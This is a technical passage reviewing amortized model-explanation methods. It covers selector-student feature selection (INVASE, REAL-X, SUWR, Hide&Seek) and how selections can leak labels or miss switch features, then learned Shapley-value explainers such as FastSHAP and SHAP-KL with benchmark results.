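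In an even shorter code, the selector can show nothing when the bit that y copies is 1, and one arbitrary bit when it is 0. The student predicts just as well and sees half a feature on average. The arbitrary bit could even be c, so the proof about switch features cannot rule out that the best solution sometimes shows them.

Removing the noise makes the problem easier to see from the user's side. If y always copies the relevant bit, inputs with different values of a and b produce these explanations:

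| a | b | c | Label y | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | b = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | a = 1 |

In the first two rows, a and b stay the same while the label and the explanation change. A user who compares the rows can see that something else must have caused the change, but no explanation shows c.

### How often methods miss the switch feature

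Ellinson and colleagues prove a more general result about switch features that also covers predictions of quantities such as sales, classification with any number of classes, and cases where both branches use the same features. It requires only that a feature affects the output through the range it falls in, such as above or below a threshold, not through its exact value.

In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. At first, the selector always shows the temperature and the student predicts as well as possible. The selector is then changed to hide the temperature on warm days, and the student treats a missing temperature as "warm". The predictions stay the same because the exact temperature doesn't matter, but the total loss is lower because the explanations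 for warm days are one feature shorter.

The same trick works with either range, but the explanation can omit the feature most often by hiding it in the more common one. If 70% of days are warm, the explanation can omit the temperature on 70% of days. In general, an explanation can omit a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range. In the standard synthetic tests, the switch feature is equally likely to be above or below zero, so this minimum is 50%.

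Despite this result, a trained selector may omit the feature less than half the time. Ellinson and colleagues point out that training may never find this solution, and that other solutions may omit the feature more often. In the standard tests, the branches use different features, so a selector could omit the switch feature every time, as in the second lemma.

Ellinson and colleagues and Jethani and colleagues both measured how often explanations included the switch feature, using the same three synthetic datasets.

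| Method | Ellinson and colleagues, median | Jethani and colleagues, by dataset |
|---|---|---|
| INVASE | about 51% | 41%, 47%, 38% |
| L2X | about 58% | 24%, 31%, 62% |
| BASE-X | – | 35%, 25%, 27% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Ellinson and colleagues consider the figures for INVASE and L2X close to their theoretical rate. For L2X, this is weak evidence of encoding, because they set it to choose five of the 11 features, and choosing five at random would include the switch feature 45% of the time. L2X also missed many of the other relevant features, so it may simply have selected poorly.

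The evidence for INVASE is much stronger, because the switch feature was almost the only relevant feature it missed. INVASE identified 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on the three datasets. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch feature wherever INVASE had missed it, these figures rose to at least 99.8%. In a single run on each dataset with a million training examples instead of 10,000, INVASE still found only 90%, 84% and 90%, as one would expect if the problem lies in the objective.

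The rate also varied widely between runs. INVASE included the switch feature for 6% of inputs when Ellinson and colleagues gave the features a correlation of 0.1, and for 84% when the correlation was 0.9. Each figure averages one run on each of the three datasets, so chance may account for some of the difference. A developer who knows only that a method trains its selector and student together can't predict how often its explanations will leave out such a feature.

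This matters when the switch feature is the one an auditor is looking for. Ellinson and colleagues generated artificial labels for 30,000 records of credit card holders and made the choice of relevant financial features depend on age. INVASE found between 58% and 80% of the relevant features in these tests, compared with at least 98% when the labels involved no switch. The lower figures include other missed features as well as age. But an auditor using such explanations to check whether a lender's model used age could see many that left it out, even though age affected every prediction.

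## Training methods that stop selections from giving away the answer

By training on a selector's masks, a student learns to infer the answer from which features the selector keeps. Jethani and colleagues introduced REAL-X, which trains the student only on random masks, so the selector has to choose features that such a student can use.

### Training the student on random masks

REAL-X has two objectives. The student g maximises

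E_{X,Y} E_r [ log g( Y | X ⊙ r ) ]

where each digit of the mask r is 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the input. The selector π maximises

E_{X,Y} E_{m∼π(X)} [ log g( Y | X ⊙ m ) − λ |m| ]

where m is the selector's mask, |m| is the number of features it shows and λ is the price of each. Y is the true label in Jethani and colleagues' tests, but it could also be the teacher's output.

Each training step takes a batch of inputs and draws two masks for every input, one at random and one from the selector. The program updates the student using only the random masks. It also runs the student on the selector's masks and uses those predictions to update only the selector.

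The selector's masks contain only zeros and ones, so REAL-X needs score-function gradients, as INVASE does. It reduces their noise with REBAR, which runs the student on both the original mask and a soft copy with values between 0 and 1. The two predictions are usually close, so using their difference makes the gradient less noisy. The subtraction alone would bias the gradient, because the soft copy depends on the mask. REBAR corrects this bias with an ordinary gradient through the soft copy, so the student must be differentiable, as a neural network is.

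A student trained on random masks estimates p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given the visible features. Because the masks are random, the student does not learn to infer the label from which features the selector chose, so the selector is not rewarded for encoding the label in its choice.

In the earlier three-bit example, the label usually copies a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Under joint training, showing only the copied bit gave a log-probability of −0.325, and also showing c added nothing. A REAL-X student reaches only −0.441 from the copied bit alone, but −0.325 when it also sees c. This is an improvement of 0.116, so the best selector shows c if λ is below 0.116.

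REAL-X removes the reward for encoding, but the best selector can still encode. If λ is between 0.116 and 0.252, it still shows only the copied bit. The student can't exploit this choice, but the choice depends on the hidden c, so the explanation encodes by the definition in the last section.

Jethani and colleagues also tried training the student to completion before training the selector, which changed EVAL-X's AUROC for the selections by at most 0.004. This order lets a developer check the student first and then reuse it to train selectors with different values of λ.

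### Tests on synthetic data and chest X-rays

Most papers on these methods use the same synthetic benchmark, which has 11 features and six rules for the label. The first three rules use the product of two features, the sum of four squares, and a non-linear sum of four other features. Each of the remaining rules switches between two of the first three, depending on the sign of the eleventh feature.

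Jethani and colleagues tested the methods on the three switching rules. REAL-X always selected the switch feature, which the jointly trained methods often missed. It also found 93.5% to 98.4% of all the relevant features, while INVASE found 80% to 86%. But irrelevant features made up 2.6% to 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% of INVASE's.

Jethani and colleagues attribute REAL-X's extra false selections to its student's harder task of predicting from randomly masked inputs. The penalty per selected feature, λ, probably contributes too. The researchers chose the most accurate setting for each method, which was a λ of 0.05 to 0.1 for REAL-X and 0.15 to 0.2 for INVASE. The lower penalty encourages REAL-X to select the switch feature, which its student needs, but it also lets in features that don't matter.

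The X-ray test used 5,600 images of normal and enlarged hearts. Two radiologists looked at 50 test images, each with the patches that four methods had selected, in random order. They ranked the methods by whether the patches gave enough information for a diagnosis, with ties allowed.

| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

REAL-X selected patches around the edges of the heart, and doctors diagnose the condition by comparing the heart's width with the chest's. EVAL-X classified only 52% to 54% of the X-rays correctly from the patches that the other three methods selected. REAL-X also ranked well ahead of BASE-X, its control. However, the radiologists were judging plausibility, and the students had learned from diagnoses, so the result provides little evidence of how well REAL-X would explain a particular teacher.

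### What a selector can still exploit

On handwritten digits, REAL-X's student was still seven percentage points more accurate than EVAL-X on the same pixels. Both models train on coin-flip masks, so a learned code cannot explain the difference. The selector has probably found masks on which its particular student happens to predict well.

Such lucky errors should be most common on masks that rarely occur in training, such as those that hide most of an image, which coin flips almost never produce. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X quickly lost accuracy as they raised the penalty, and they suspect the same cause. Drawing the number of visible features uniformly, as Covert and colleagues do, would train the student on more masks that leave few features visible.

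*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* proves that a selection leaks nothing if and only if the probability of making it depends solely on the values it shows. For a problem with ten yes-or-no features, the paper calculates the lowest error that any selector can reach without leaking. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all had lower errors, so all three leaked.

A smaller example shows how REAL-X can do this without a code. Suppose the output is 1 only if two random bits are both 1. A selector that reads both bits can show both when both are 1 and otherwise show just one 0, which is enough to determine the output. The student is then always right, and the selector shows 1.25 bits on average. To match that accuracy, a selector that cannot use hidden values must first show either a fixed bit or one chosen at random, then show the other if the first is 1. This takes 1.5 bits on average.

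The first selector leaks, because showing one 0 makes it more likely that the hidden bit is 1. But the visible 0 is a good reason for the output, and a user who relies on it draws the right conclusion. A method that beats the limit therefore leaks something about the hidden features, but its explanations are not necessarily misleading.

### Revealing features one at a time

The same paper proposes a method that meets the strict condition, called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). It starts with every feature hidden. At each step the selector receives only the features revealed so far, and either stops or reveals more. It cannot hide a revealed feature again. No decision uses a value that stays hidden, so the final selection cannot reveal anything about those values.

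In the three-bit example, SUWR could reveal c first and then a or b, depending on the value of c. This explanation includes the switch feature and shows the order in which the features mattered. On the synthetic benchmark, SUWR selected the switch feature for every input and learned to reveal it first.

However, SUWR has to make its first selection without any information about the input, so that selection is the same for every input, apart from random variation. This is reasonable for a table, where one column may be a sensible place to start, or for centred images of clothing, on which SUWR also did well. It is poorly suited to film reviews, because the decisive word can be anywhere. SUWR also runs its selector once per step, which is slow for long inputs unless each step reveals a large patch.

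### An opponent that predicts from the hidden features

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, keep joint training but add a second student, the opponent, which sees only the features the selector hides. They describe a selector that hides the first half of the features for positive examples and the second half for negative ones. The ordinary student can infer the class from which half it sees, but so can the opponent, which sees the other half.

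The method looks for the selector that maximises

I(X_S ; Y) − I(X_rest ; Y)

where Y is the teacher's output, X_S contains the selected features and X_rest the others. In each round, the program first trains both students to predict the teacher's output. It then updates the selector to help the ordinary student and hinder the opponent. The selector receives the teacher's output as well as the input.

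Both students can work out the mask M from what is missing, so in practice the objective includes M in both terms. If the opponent's term has weight w, the chain rule for mutual information turns the objective into

(1 − w) I(M ; Y) + I(X_S ; Y | M) − w I(X_rest ; Y | M)

The first term rewards a mask that reveals the output by itself. It is zero when w is 1, as it was for four of the five datasets. For the fifth, handwritten digits, w was 0.001, which keeps almost all of the reward.

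Even when w is 1, the objective can favour encoding, for example when the teacher outputs the majority of three random bits and the selector may show only one of them.

| Selector | Student's information | Opponent's information | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the first bit | 0.19 bits | 0.50 bits | −0.31 |
| Shows the first bit for output 1, the second for output 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
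| Shows a random bit that agrees with the output | 1 bit | 0.25 bits | 0.75 |

Only the first selector doesn't encode, and it scores worst. The third scores highest and is an example of prediction-based encoding. A single bit agrees with the majority only 75% of the time, but the bit this selector reveals always agrees because the selector picked it to match.

Liang and colleagues offer a proof that their method encourages the mask to be independent of the output. The proof assumes that training makes the hidden features and the mask, taken together, independent of the output. This did not happen in their experiments, where a model trained on the hidden words of film reviews still matched the teacher's classification 81.8% of the time.

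The opponent did affect the results on those reviews, where the selector chose ten words. The table shows how often the teacher and a newly trained student reproduced the original classification from those ten words.

| Training | Teacher | New student |
|---|---|---|
| With the opponent | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Without the opponent | 78.3% | 99.3% |

Without the opponent, the new student did far better than the teacher on the same words. A code would explain this, since the new student could learn it and the teacher could not. With the opponent, the gap almost disappeared.

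But the teacher's score of 98.5% does not rule out prediction-based encoding. A selector that receives the teacher's output can pick words that suggest it, such as "terrible" in a sentence about the reviewer's day. When Liang and colleagues withheld that output from the selector, the score fell to 92.5%. The 20 Tencent employees who guessed the sentiment from the selected words agreed with the teacher 93% of the time, but they could not have noticed this encoding either. None of the five datasets had a known set of relevant features, so the experiments don't show whether the method finds switch features.

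### Blending in random values

A code based on blanks works only if the student can tell which features are missing. Hide&Seek, which Ellinson and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trains the selector and student together but fills the gaps with plausible values. For each feature j, the student receives

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j

For each feature j, the student receives m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j, where x_j is the real value, x̂_j is the value in the same column of another row chosen at random, and m_j is a number between 0 and 1 from the selector. If the real value is 2, the random one is −1 and the mask is 0.8, the student receives 1.4. The blend changes smoothly with the mask, so ordinary gradients can pass from the student to the selector. After training, the explanation lists the features whose mask is above 0.5.

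In the café example, a jointly trained student could learn that a blank temperature meant a warm day. Hide&Seek instead replaces a hidden temperature with one from some other day, which is often misleading. This makes the predictions worse, so training pushes the selector to show the real temperature.

The two networks minimise

E [ −log g( Y | z ) + (λ_t / d) Σ_j m_j ]

where d is the number of features and λ_t = (t/T)² λ_max at step t of T. The growing penalty matters a great deal. Averaged over the six synthetic rules, Hide&Seek found 98% of the relevant features with this schedule, but only 78% when the penalty grew in a straight line. Higher powers than the square found slightly more, at the cost of more false selections.

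Ellinson and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each rule. The table gives the median percentage of relevant features found, followed by the percentage of selections that were irrelevant.

| Rule for the label | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 100 / 0 |
| Sum of four squares | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| Non-linear sum | 99 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 91 / 0 |
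| Switch between product and squares | 99 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 90 / 4 |
| Switch between product and non-linear sum | 97 / 3 | 88 / 9 | 83 / 1 |
| Switch between squares and non-linear sum | 98 / 4 | 91 / 4 | 90 / 9 |

Hide&Seek took five seconds to train and explain the test data, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Some of this difference comes from network size and training length. Hide&Seek's networks had about 3,000 parameters in total, REAL-X's 57,000 and INVASE's 100,000, and INVASE trained for 10,000 epochs while the other two trained for 500. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the times don't reliably indicate how long each method would take on large images or long texts.

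### What the guarantee covers

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leaks are impossible if the mask contains only zeros and ones and the replacement values are drawn from p(X_rest | x_S), the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. The student's input would then have the same distribution as real data, so nothing would show which features were replaced. The actual method meets neither condition, since its masks contain fractions and it draws each replacement independently.

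Fractional masks are a serious problem for yes-or-no features. Suppose a column contains only zeros and ones and its mask is 0.3. The student receives 1 if the real and random values are both 1, 0.3 if only the real one is, 0.7 if only the random one is, and 0 if neither is. The student can therefore always recover the real value, yet the explanation leaves the feature out because 0.3 is below 0.5, and the selector receives less than a third of the full penalty for it. The tests with known answers could not expose this problem because all their relevant features were numeric. A developer can check for it by rounding the masks to 0 or 1 after training and checking whether the student stays accurate.

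Independent draws cause a different problem when features are correlated. A replacement may clash with the visible values, and a student could learn to detect the clash. Ellinson and colleagues tested this by giving every pair of features the same correlation, up to 0.9. Hide&Seek still selected the switch feature for at least 99.4% of inputs. They also tried a more elaborate way of drawing replacements that accounts for correlations, but it did no better. These results are encouraging, but a larger student might learn to detect clashes that such a small one misses.

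Better draws also cannot fix the argument's assumption that the mask is fixed, when the selector's mask actually depends on the input. Suppose the output copies the second of two independent random bits, and the selector always hides the second bit and shows the first only when the two are equal. The first bit always matches the output when shown, and its random replacement matches half the time when it is hidden. The first bit that the student receives therefore matches the output 75% of the time, so the selection leaks the answer through an irrelevant bit even though the example meets both conditions.

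Random replacement thus makes a code noisy without ruling it out. In this example, at every penalty, either showing the second bit or showing nothing gives a lower loss than using the code. A code could give the lowest loss when an honest explanation needs many features. For example, if the output depended on whether eight bits contained an odd number of ones, showing fewer than eight would reveal nothing about the output, and signalling through an irrelevant ninth bit would give a lower loss at some penalties.

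### Results on correlated and larger data

Ellinson and colleagues' credit card data, in which age was the switch feature, has strongly correlated columns, such as the bills for consecutive months. The table shows the F1 score for the same six rules. F1 combines the share of relevant features found with the share of selections that were relevant, and a perfect score is 100.

| Rule for the label | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE |
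|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 99 | 86 | 100 |
| Sum of four squares | 67 | 59 | 100 |
| Non-linear sum | 100 | 69 | 99 |
| Switch between product and squares | 74 | 62 | 57 |
| Switch between product and non-linear sum | 81 | 66 | 74 |
| Switch between squares and non-linear sum | 71 | 52 | 62 |

INVASE beat both remedies on the first two rules, and by a wide margin on the second, where REAL-X found only 49% of the relevant features. When two columns are nearly copies of each other, one may be enough to predict the label, but the benchmark counts the omitted copy as a mistake. That might explain some of REAL-X's low score, although INVASE is also penalized for each feature it selects and still found all the relevant ones.

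Hide&Seek performed best on all three switching rules, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected on them were irrelevant. An auditor who used it to check whether a prediction depended on age would often find that it also listed columns that had no effect on the prediction.

Adding 89 columns of noise to the synthetic benchmark also changed how the methods ranked. On the rule that switches between squares and the non-linear sum, INVASE scored 84, Hide&Seek 70 and REAL-X 68. On the product rule, INVASE scored 0 with the penalty found by normal tuning and 100 with half that penalty. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the columns, raised Hide&Seek's score on every rule, including from 90 to 100 on the product rule.

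All of these comparisons come from people proposing one of the methods, which matters because the results vary so much between groups. On the rule that switches between the product and the squares, irrelevant features made up 11% of REAL-X's selections when Jethani and colleagues ran it, 15% when Ellinson and colleagues did, and 42% in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*. The same paper reported 20% for its own method, SUWR.

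### Choosing a method

For a table with a few dozen numeric columns, Hide&Seek is a sensible first choice because it is quick enough to run many times with different penalties. If important columns contain yes-or-no answers or categories, REAL-X is safer because it shows each feature completely or not at all. With either method, it is best to treat nearly identical columns as one feature.

REAL-X has the strongest evidence for images, which comes from the X-rays and from EVAL-X's scores on the digits. Ellinson and colleagues showed the patches that Hide&Seek selected on images of threes and eights, but did not score them with an independent model. A developer using REAL-X on images should select patches instead of pixels and train the student on many sparse masks. The same advice applies to text, although Jethani and colleagues did not test REAL-X there.

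SUWR is suitable when someone needs proof that hidden features played no part in the selection, as long as a fixed starting point makes sense. The opponent in Adversarial Infidelity Learning helps find words whose removal changes the teacher's output, but it is a poor choice for an audit, particularly if the selector also receives the teacher's output.

Repeating the credit card experiment on a new dataset is a better way to choose between REAL-X and Hide&Seek for that dataset than relying on published rankings. The developer keeps the real inputs, invents a rule for the output that includes a switch feature, and counts how often each method finds the features in the rule. INVASE is also worth testing, since it may do better if the data have no switch features.

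## Learning importance scores in place of subsets

A selector lists features without showing how much each one matters. Importance scores do show this, and they can be computed without a selector from a student trained on random masks. The student's output for a mask estimates v(S), the prediction from the visible features S, and the Shapley formula needs only these values. A developer can therefore run KernelSHAP on the student instead of the teacher. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls this KernelSHAP-S.

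KernelSHAP-S avoids giving the teacher unfamiliar inputs, but it is slow. It took 586 minutes to explain 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class image dataset. FastSHAP took about two seconds, because it trains another network in advance to output the scores in one pass.

### Training a network to output Shapley values

KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for each input x and class y. FastSHAP replaces these regressions with a single network, the *explainer*, which reads the full input and outputs a score φ_i for every feature. As in KernelSHAP, the scores must add up to v(all) − v(∅), and the program draws masks S in proportion to the Shapley weights. It trains the explainer to minimise the regression's error, averaged over inputs and classes:

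E_x E_y E_S [ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i(x, y) )² ]

The explainer can give different scores for every input and class, so the best explainer minimises the error for each of them separately. The Shapley values are the only solution to each regression, so the best explainer outputs them. As with the student, this result assumes unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training.

Training the explainer requires no Shapley values. At each step, the program draws an input, a class and a mask, runs the student to get v(S), and adjusts the explainer to bring the sum of the visible features' scores closer to v(S) − v(∅).

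In the earlier "not good" example, showing "good" alone raises the output by 0.45 and showing "not" alone leaves it unchanged. The two scores must add up to −0.45, so if "good" has a score of a, "not" has a score of −0.45 − a. When the mask shows only "good", the squared error is (0.45 − a)², which is lowest when a is 0.45. When it shows only "not", the squared error is (0.45 + a)², which is lowest when a is −0.45. The average of the two errors is 0.2025 + a², which is lowest when a is 0. The explainer therefore learns the Shapley values from these two masks, 0 for "good" and −0.45 for "not".

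The gradient from a single mask is misleading here. Even when a is already 0, the gradient is −0.9 for one mask and 0.9 for the other. FastSHAP reduces this noise by pairing each mask with its opposite, and in this example the two gradients cancel.

### Making the scores add up

The explainer's raw scores, φ̂, usually have the wrong sum. FastSHAP divides the gap equally among the d features:

φ_i = φ̂_i + (1/d) [ v(all) − v(∅) − Σ_j φ̂_j ]

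This correction never increases the distance from the true Shapley values. Let e_i be the error in the raw score of feature i, and ē the average error. The true scores have the right sum, so the gap is −dē, and the correction subtracts ē from every error. The sum of squared errors becomes

Σ (e_i − ē)² = Σ e_i² − dē²

If the raw scores for "good" and "not" are 0.15 and −0.40, they add up to −0.25 instead of −0.45. The correction subtracts 0.10 from each, which gives 0.05 and −0.50, and the sum of squared errors falls from 0.025 to 0.005. But this guarantee applies only to the scores as a whole, so a score that was already right will move away from the truth if the others have the wrong sum.

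The correction helps most when it is also applied during training. On census data, Jethani and colleagues found that the average distance from the Shapley values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when they applied it only after training, and 0.023 when they applied it during and after training.

### Accuracy and speed

The accuracy tests used KernelSHAP scores, run to convergence, as the reference. On three tables with 12, 60 and 96 columns, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP pass. The most efficient alternative needed 200 to 500. Because the reference scores came from the same student, these tests measure how well the explainer reproduces the student's Shapley values but can't detect errors in the student.

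Exact Shapley values took too much computation for images, so the researchers removed or revealed image regions in order of importance and measured how often a separate evaluator model agreed with the teacher's classification. The next section examines this test. On Imagenette, removing the top regions first gave an average agreement of 0.51 for FastSHAP and 0.61 for KernelSHAP-S, where lower is better. Revealing them first gave 0.79 for FastSHAP and 0.82 for KernelSHAP-S, where higher is better. The two methods estimate the same Shapley values, so at least one of them must have been noticeably inaccurate.

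### Shapley values for vision transformers

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) adapted FastSHAP to transformers that divide an image into 196 patches. Their method, ViT Shapley, hides a patch by preventing other patches from attending to it. The teacher's predictions still got worse when many patches were hidden, so they fine-tuned a copy of the teacher on images with hidden patches and used it as the student. The explainer is also a fine-tuned transformer.

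They proved that the training loss limits the explainer's error. If the scores have the right sum, then

average distance from the Shapley values ≤ √( 2 H_{d−1} (L − L*) )

where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would give, and H_{d−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). For 196 patches, H is about 5.9. In the "not good" example, L − L* is a² and H is 1, so the limit is √2 |a|, which is exactly the distance. But L* is 0.2025 in that example, and nobody knows its value for a real image. A high loss can therefore mean either that the explainer is poor or that the features interact strongly.

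Covert, Kim and Lee tested ViT Shapley on X-rays of bones and joints by removing patches from most to least important and averaging the probability of the correct class across the steps. The average was 0.31 with ViT Shapley's ranking, 0.54 with the best of ten other methods and 0.85 with a random order. They also found that KernelSHAP would need about 120,000 model runs per image to estimate Shapley values as accurately as ViT Shapley.

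The X-ray test used the same student that had trained the explainer, which could favour ViT Shapley. On Imagenette, ViT Shapley also did best with a separately trained evaluator. But several other methods beat it when the researchers retrained a classifier on images without the patches ranked most important. They think the outline of the missing area revealed the object. When they retrained without information about the patches' positions, ViT Shapley again did best as long as few patches were missing.

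### Cheaper training and irregular inputs

FastSHAP needs new model runs at every training step, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Another option is to estimate the Shapley values of some training examples once and train the explainer to predict them. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* and explained text up to 60 times faster than traditional methods. Their explainer also gives the same scores every time, whereas the words ranked most important often changed between estimates made from a small number of random masks.

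*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) reports that explainers trained on noisy importance estimates, which take little compute, can be more accurate than the usual approximations. Squared error is lowest when the explainer predicts the average target, so random errors tend to cancel across similar inputs. Training may fail if the estimates are too noisy, and it is hard to predict how much compute they will need.

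Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, used noisy estimates to train Seq2SHAP, an explainer for models that answer questions about images. It scores how far each word or image region moves the answer towards the one the model would give from the text alone. Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per answer, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 model runs. A summary of the scores, one number per answer, had a correlation of about 0.99 with KernelSHAP's, but the scores for individual words could be less accurate. KernelSHAP with 200 runs matched the 1,500-run results slightly better than Seq2SHAP did and took 3.3 seconds, so Seq2SHAP is about 25 times faster at similar accuracy, compared with the headline figure of 187.

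FastSHAP also assumes that every input has the same features in the same places. This is a problem for models of physical systems such as airflow, where the measurement points can differ from one case to the next. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer that outputs importance per unit of space. Adding this up over a region gives the region's score, so the same explainer works with coarse and fine grids.

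OperatorSHAP was tested on the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow. With 64 grid points, its scores had a correlation of 0.995 with a reference computed from 300,000 model runs, compared with 0.999 for KernelSHAP. With 1,024 points, OperatorSHAP's correlation was 0.90, while KernelSHAP's fell to 0.05 because 2,048 runs were far too few for so many features. Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's gradients and needs no training, reached 0.96. However, it gave every point a score of zero when the output was a yes-or-no decision, because such an output has no useful gradient.

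### When training in advance pays

Training an explainer is worthwhile if it will produce enough explanations to make up for the time spent training it. The table shows the reported training times divided by the time KernelSHAP took per explanation. The figures for photographs come from the FastSHAP paper, and the medical figures come from Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath.

| Input | FastSHAP training | KernelSHAP, per explanation | Explanations to break even |
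|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette photographs | 2.4 hours | 65 seconds | about 130 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 11.6 hours | 27 seconds | about 1,500 |
| Heart recordings (ECGs) | 0.9 hours | 4 seconds | about 830 |
| Photographs of the retina | 60 hours | 153 seconds | about 1,400 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 34 hours | 26 seconds | about 4,600 |

For OperatorSHAP, the break-even point was between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations, depending on the physical system and the method it replaced. A user who doesn't need Shapley values could instead use Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that requires no training. Grad-CAM explained 1,000 Imagenette photographs in 18 seconds, so FastSHAP would have to explain more than half a million photographs to take less time than Grad-CAM.

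These figures hold only if the teacher stays the same. If its owner retrains it, the student and the explainer need retraining too. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model. A hospital that attaches an explanation to every scan might need that many, but an auditor who wants to examine 50 loan decisions would do better to run KernelSHAP on a student.

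A trained explainer can also be less accurate than the method it replaces. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath suspect that FastSHAP overfitted to their discharge summaries. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a network with FastSHAP's objective to explain signals such as heartbeats. The network was about 1,000 times faster than their full calculation, but its explanations became less faithful on synthetic signals with little structure. Before relying on an explainer, a developer can run KernelSHAP to convergence on a few dozen new inputs and compare its scores with the explainer's.

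### Scores for one class can hide the evidence against it

People often turn importance scores into a short explanation by showing only the highest-scoring features. But even a good ranking may not give the best subset of every size. Suppose two features determine the output together but reveal little separately, while a third almost determines it alone. The best single feature is the third, but the best pair is the other two, and no ranking can produce both.

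A more serious problem is that FastSHAP, like LIME and KernelSHAP, scores features for one class at a time, so features that count against the class get negative scores and drop out of the short list. For the class "positive", the top-scoring word in "not good" is "good", with a score of 0. A reader who sees only that word would expect a probability of 0.95, but the output for the full review is 0.05.

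In a hypothetical example from Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, a discharge summary includes the phrase "pt [patient] denies chest pain", and the full text implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

They prove three lemmas about this problem. The first is about scores for the true label, which researchers may use when they test explanations on labelled data. For some data and some scoring methods, the top features predict the label better on average than the full input does. In their proof, the label is 1 with probability x₁/2 + 1/4, where x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second feature never changes. The explanation shows x₁ when x₁ favours the true label and the constant feature otherwise. If x₁ is 0.1 and the label is 1, the full input gives that label a probability of 0.30, but the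 constant feature alone gives it 0.50. Across all inputs, the average log-probability of the label rises from −0.650 to −0.549. The increase is possible only because the method used the label to choose which feature to show.

The second lemma is that a method without access to the true label cannot do better than the full input on average, because everything it shows comes from that input. The lemma also applies to scores for the teacher's predicted class, because the teacher computes that class from the input.

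According to the third lemma, scores for the predicted class can still make that class look too likely for some inputs. The proof uses two yes-or-no features. Feature x₁ is 1 for 80% of inputs, and x₂ is 1 for half of them. Class A is certain when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Otherwise its probability is 0.5 and two other classes share the rest, so A is always the predicted class. When both features are 1, an explanation that shows only x₁ gives A a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

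### Scoring features for the whole prediction

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose scoring features by how closely they reproduce the probabilities of all the classes. They define the value of a subset as

v(S) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

where both sets of probabilities come from the student. The value is zero when the visible features give the same probabilities as the full input, and negative otherwise. SHAP-KL calculates Shapley values for this v with a separate regression for each input, and FastSHAP-KL trains an explainer to output them. Either method gives one list of scores per input, instead of one per class.

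The two kinds of Shapley value differ on the third lemma's example. The last two columns give the probability of class A when only the top-scoring feature is visible.

| x₁ | x₂ | Share of inputs | Full input | Top feature for class A | Top feature by SHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

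The scores for class A overstate its probability for half of the inputs, while SHAP-KL's scores never overstate it. SHAP-KL may still overstate a class's probability in other cases, because any incomplete explanation may leave out evidence against the class.

### Results on clinical data

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested ten methods on three medical tasks: detecting a fault in the heart's electrical conduction from ECGs, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries.

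They first computed class-specific scores for the true label. On all three tasks, the top features from many of these methods predicted the label better than the full input did. Errors in the student could explain part of this. But the top features from SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which do not use the label, beat the full input by a much smaller margin, so most of the improvement probably came from using the label to compute the scores.

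They then used the predicted class, as anyone explaining a new case would have to. The table shows the average log-probability of the true label as more of the top features become visible. Higher values (closer to zero) are better. SHAP-S is their name for KernelSHAP run on a student, so each KL method has a class-specific counterpart.

| Method | ECGs | Retina | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
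| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |

Both KL methods beat their counterparts on the ECGs and the retina photographs, although SHAP-KL's lead on the photographs was within the margin of error. The class-specific methods were slightly ahead on the discharge summaries, but all the methods scored nearly the same there, with every score equivalent to a probability of 53% or 54% for the true label.

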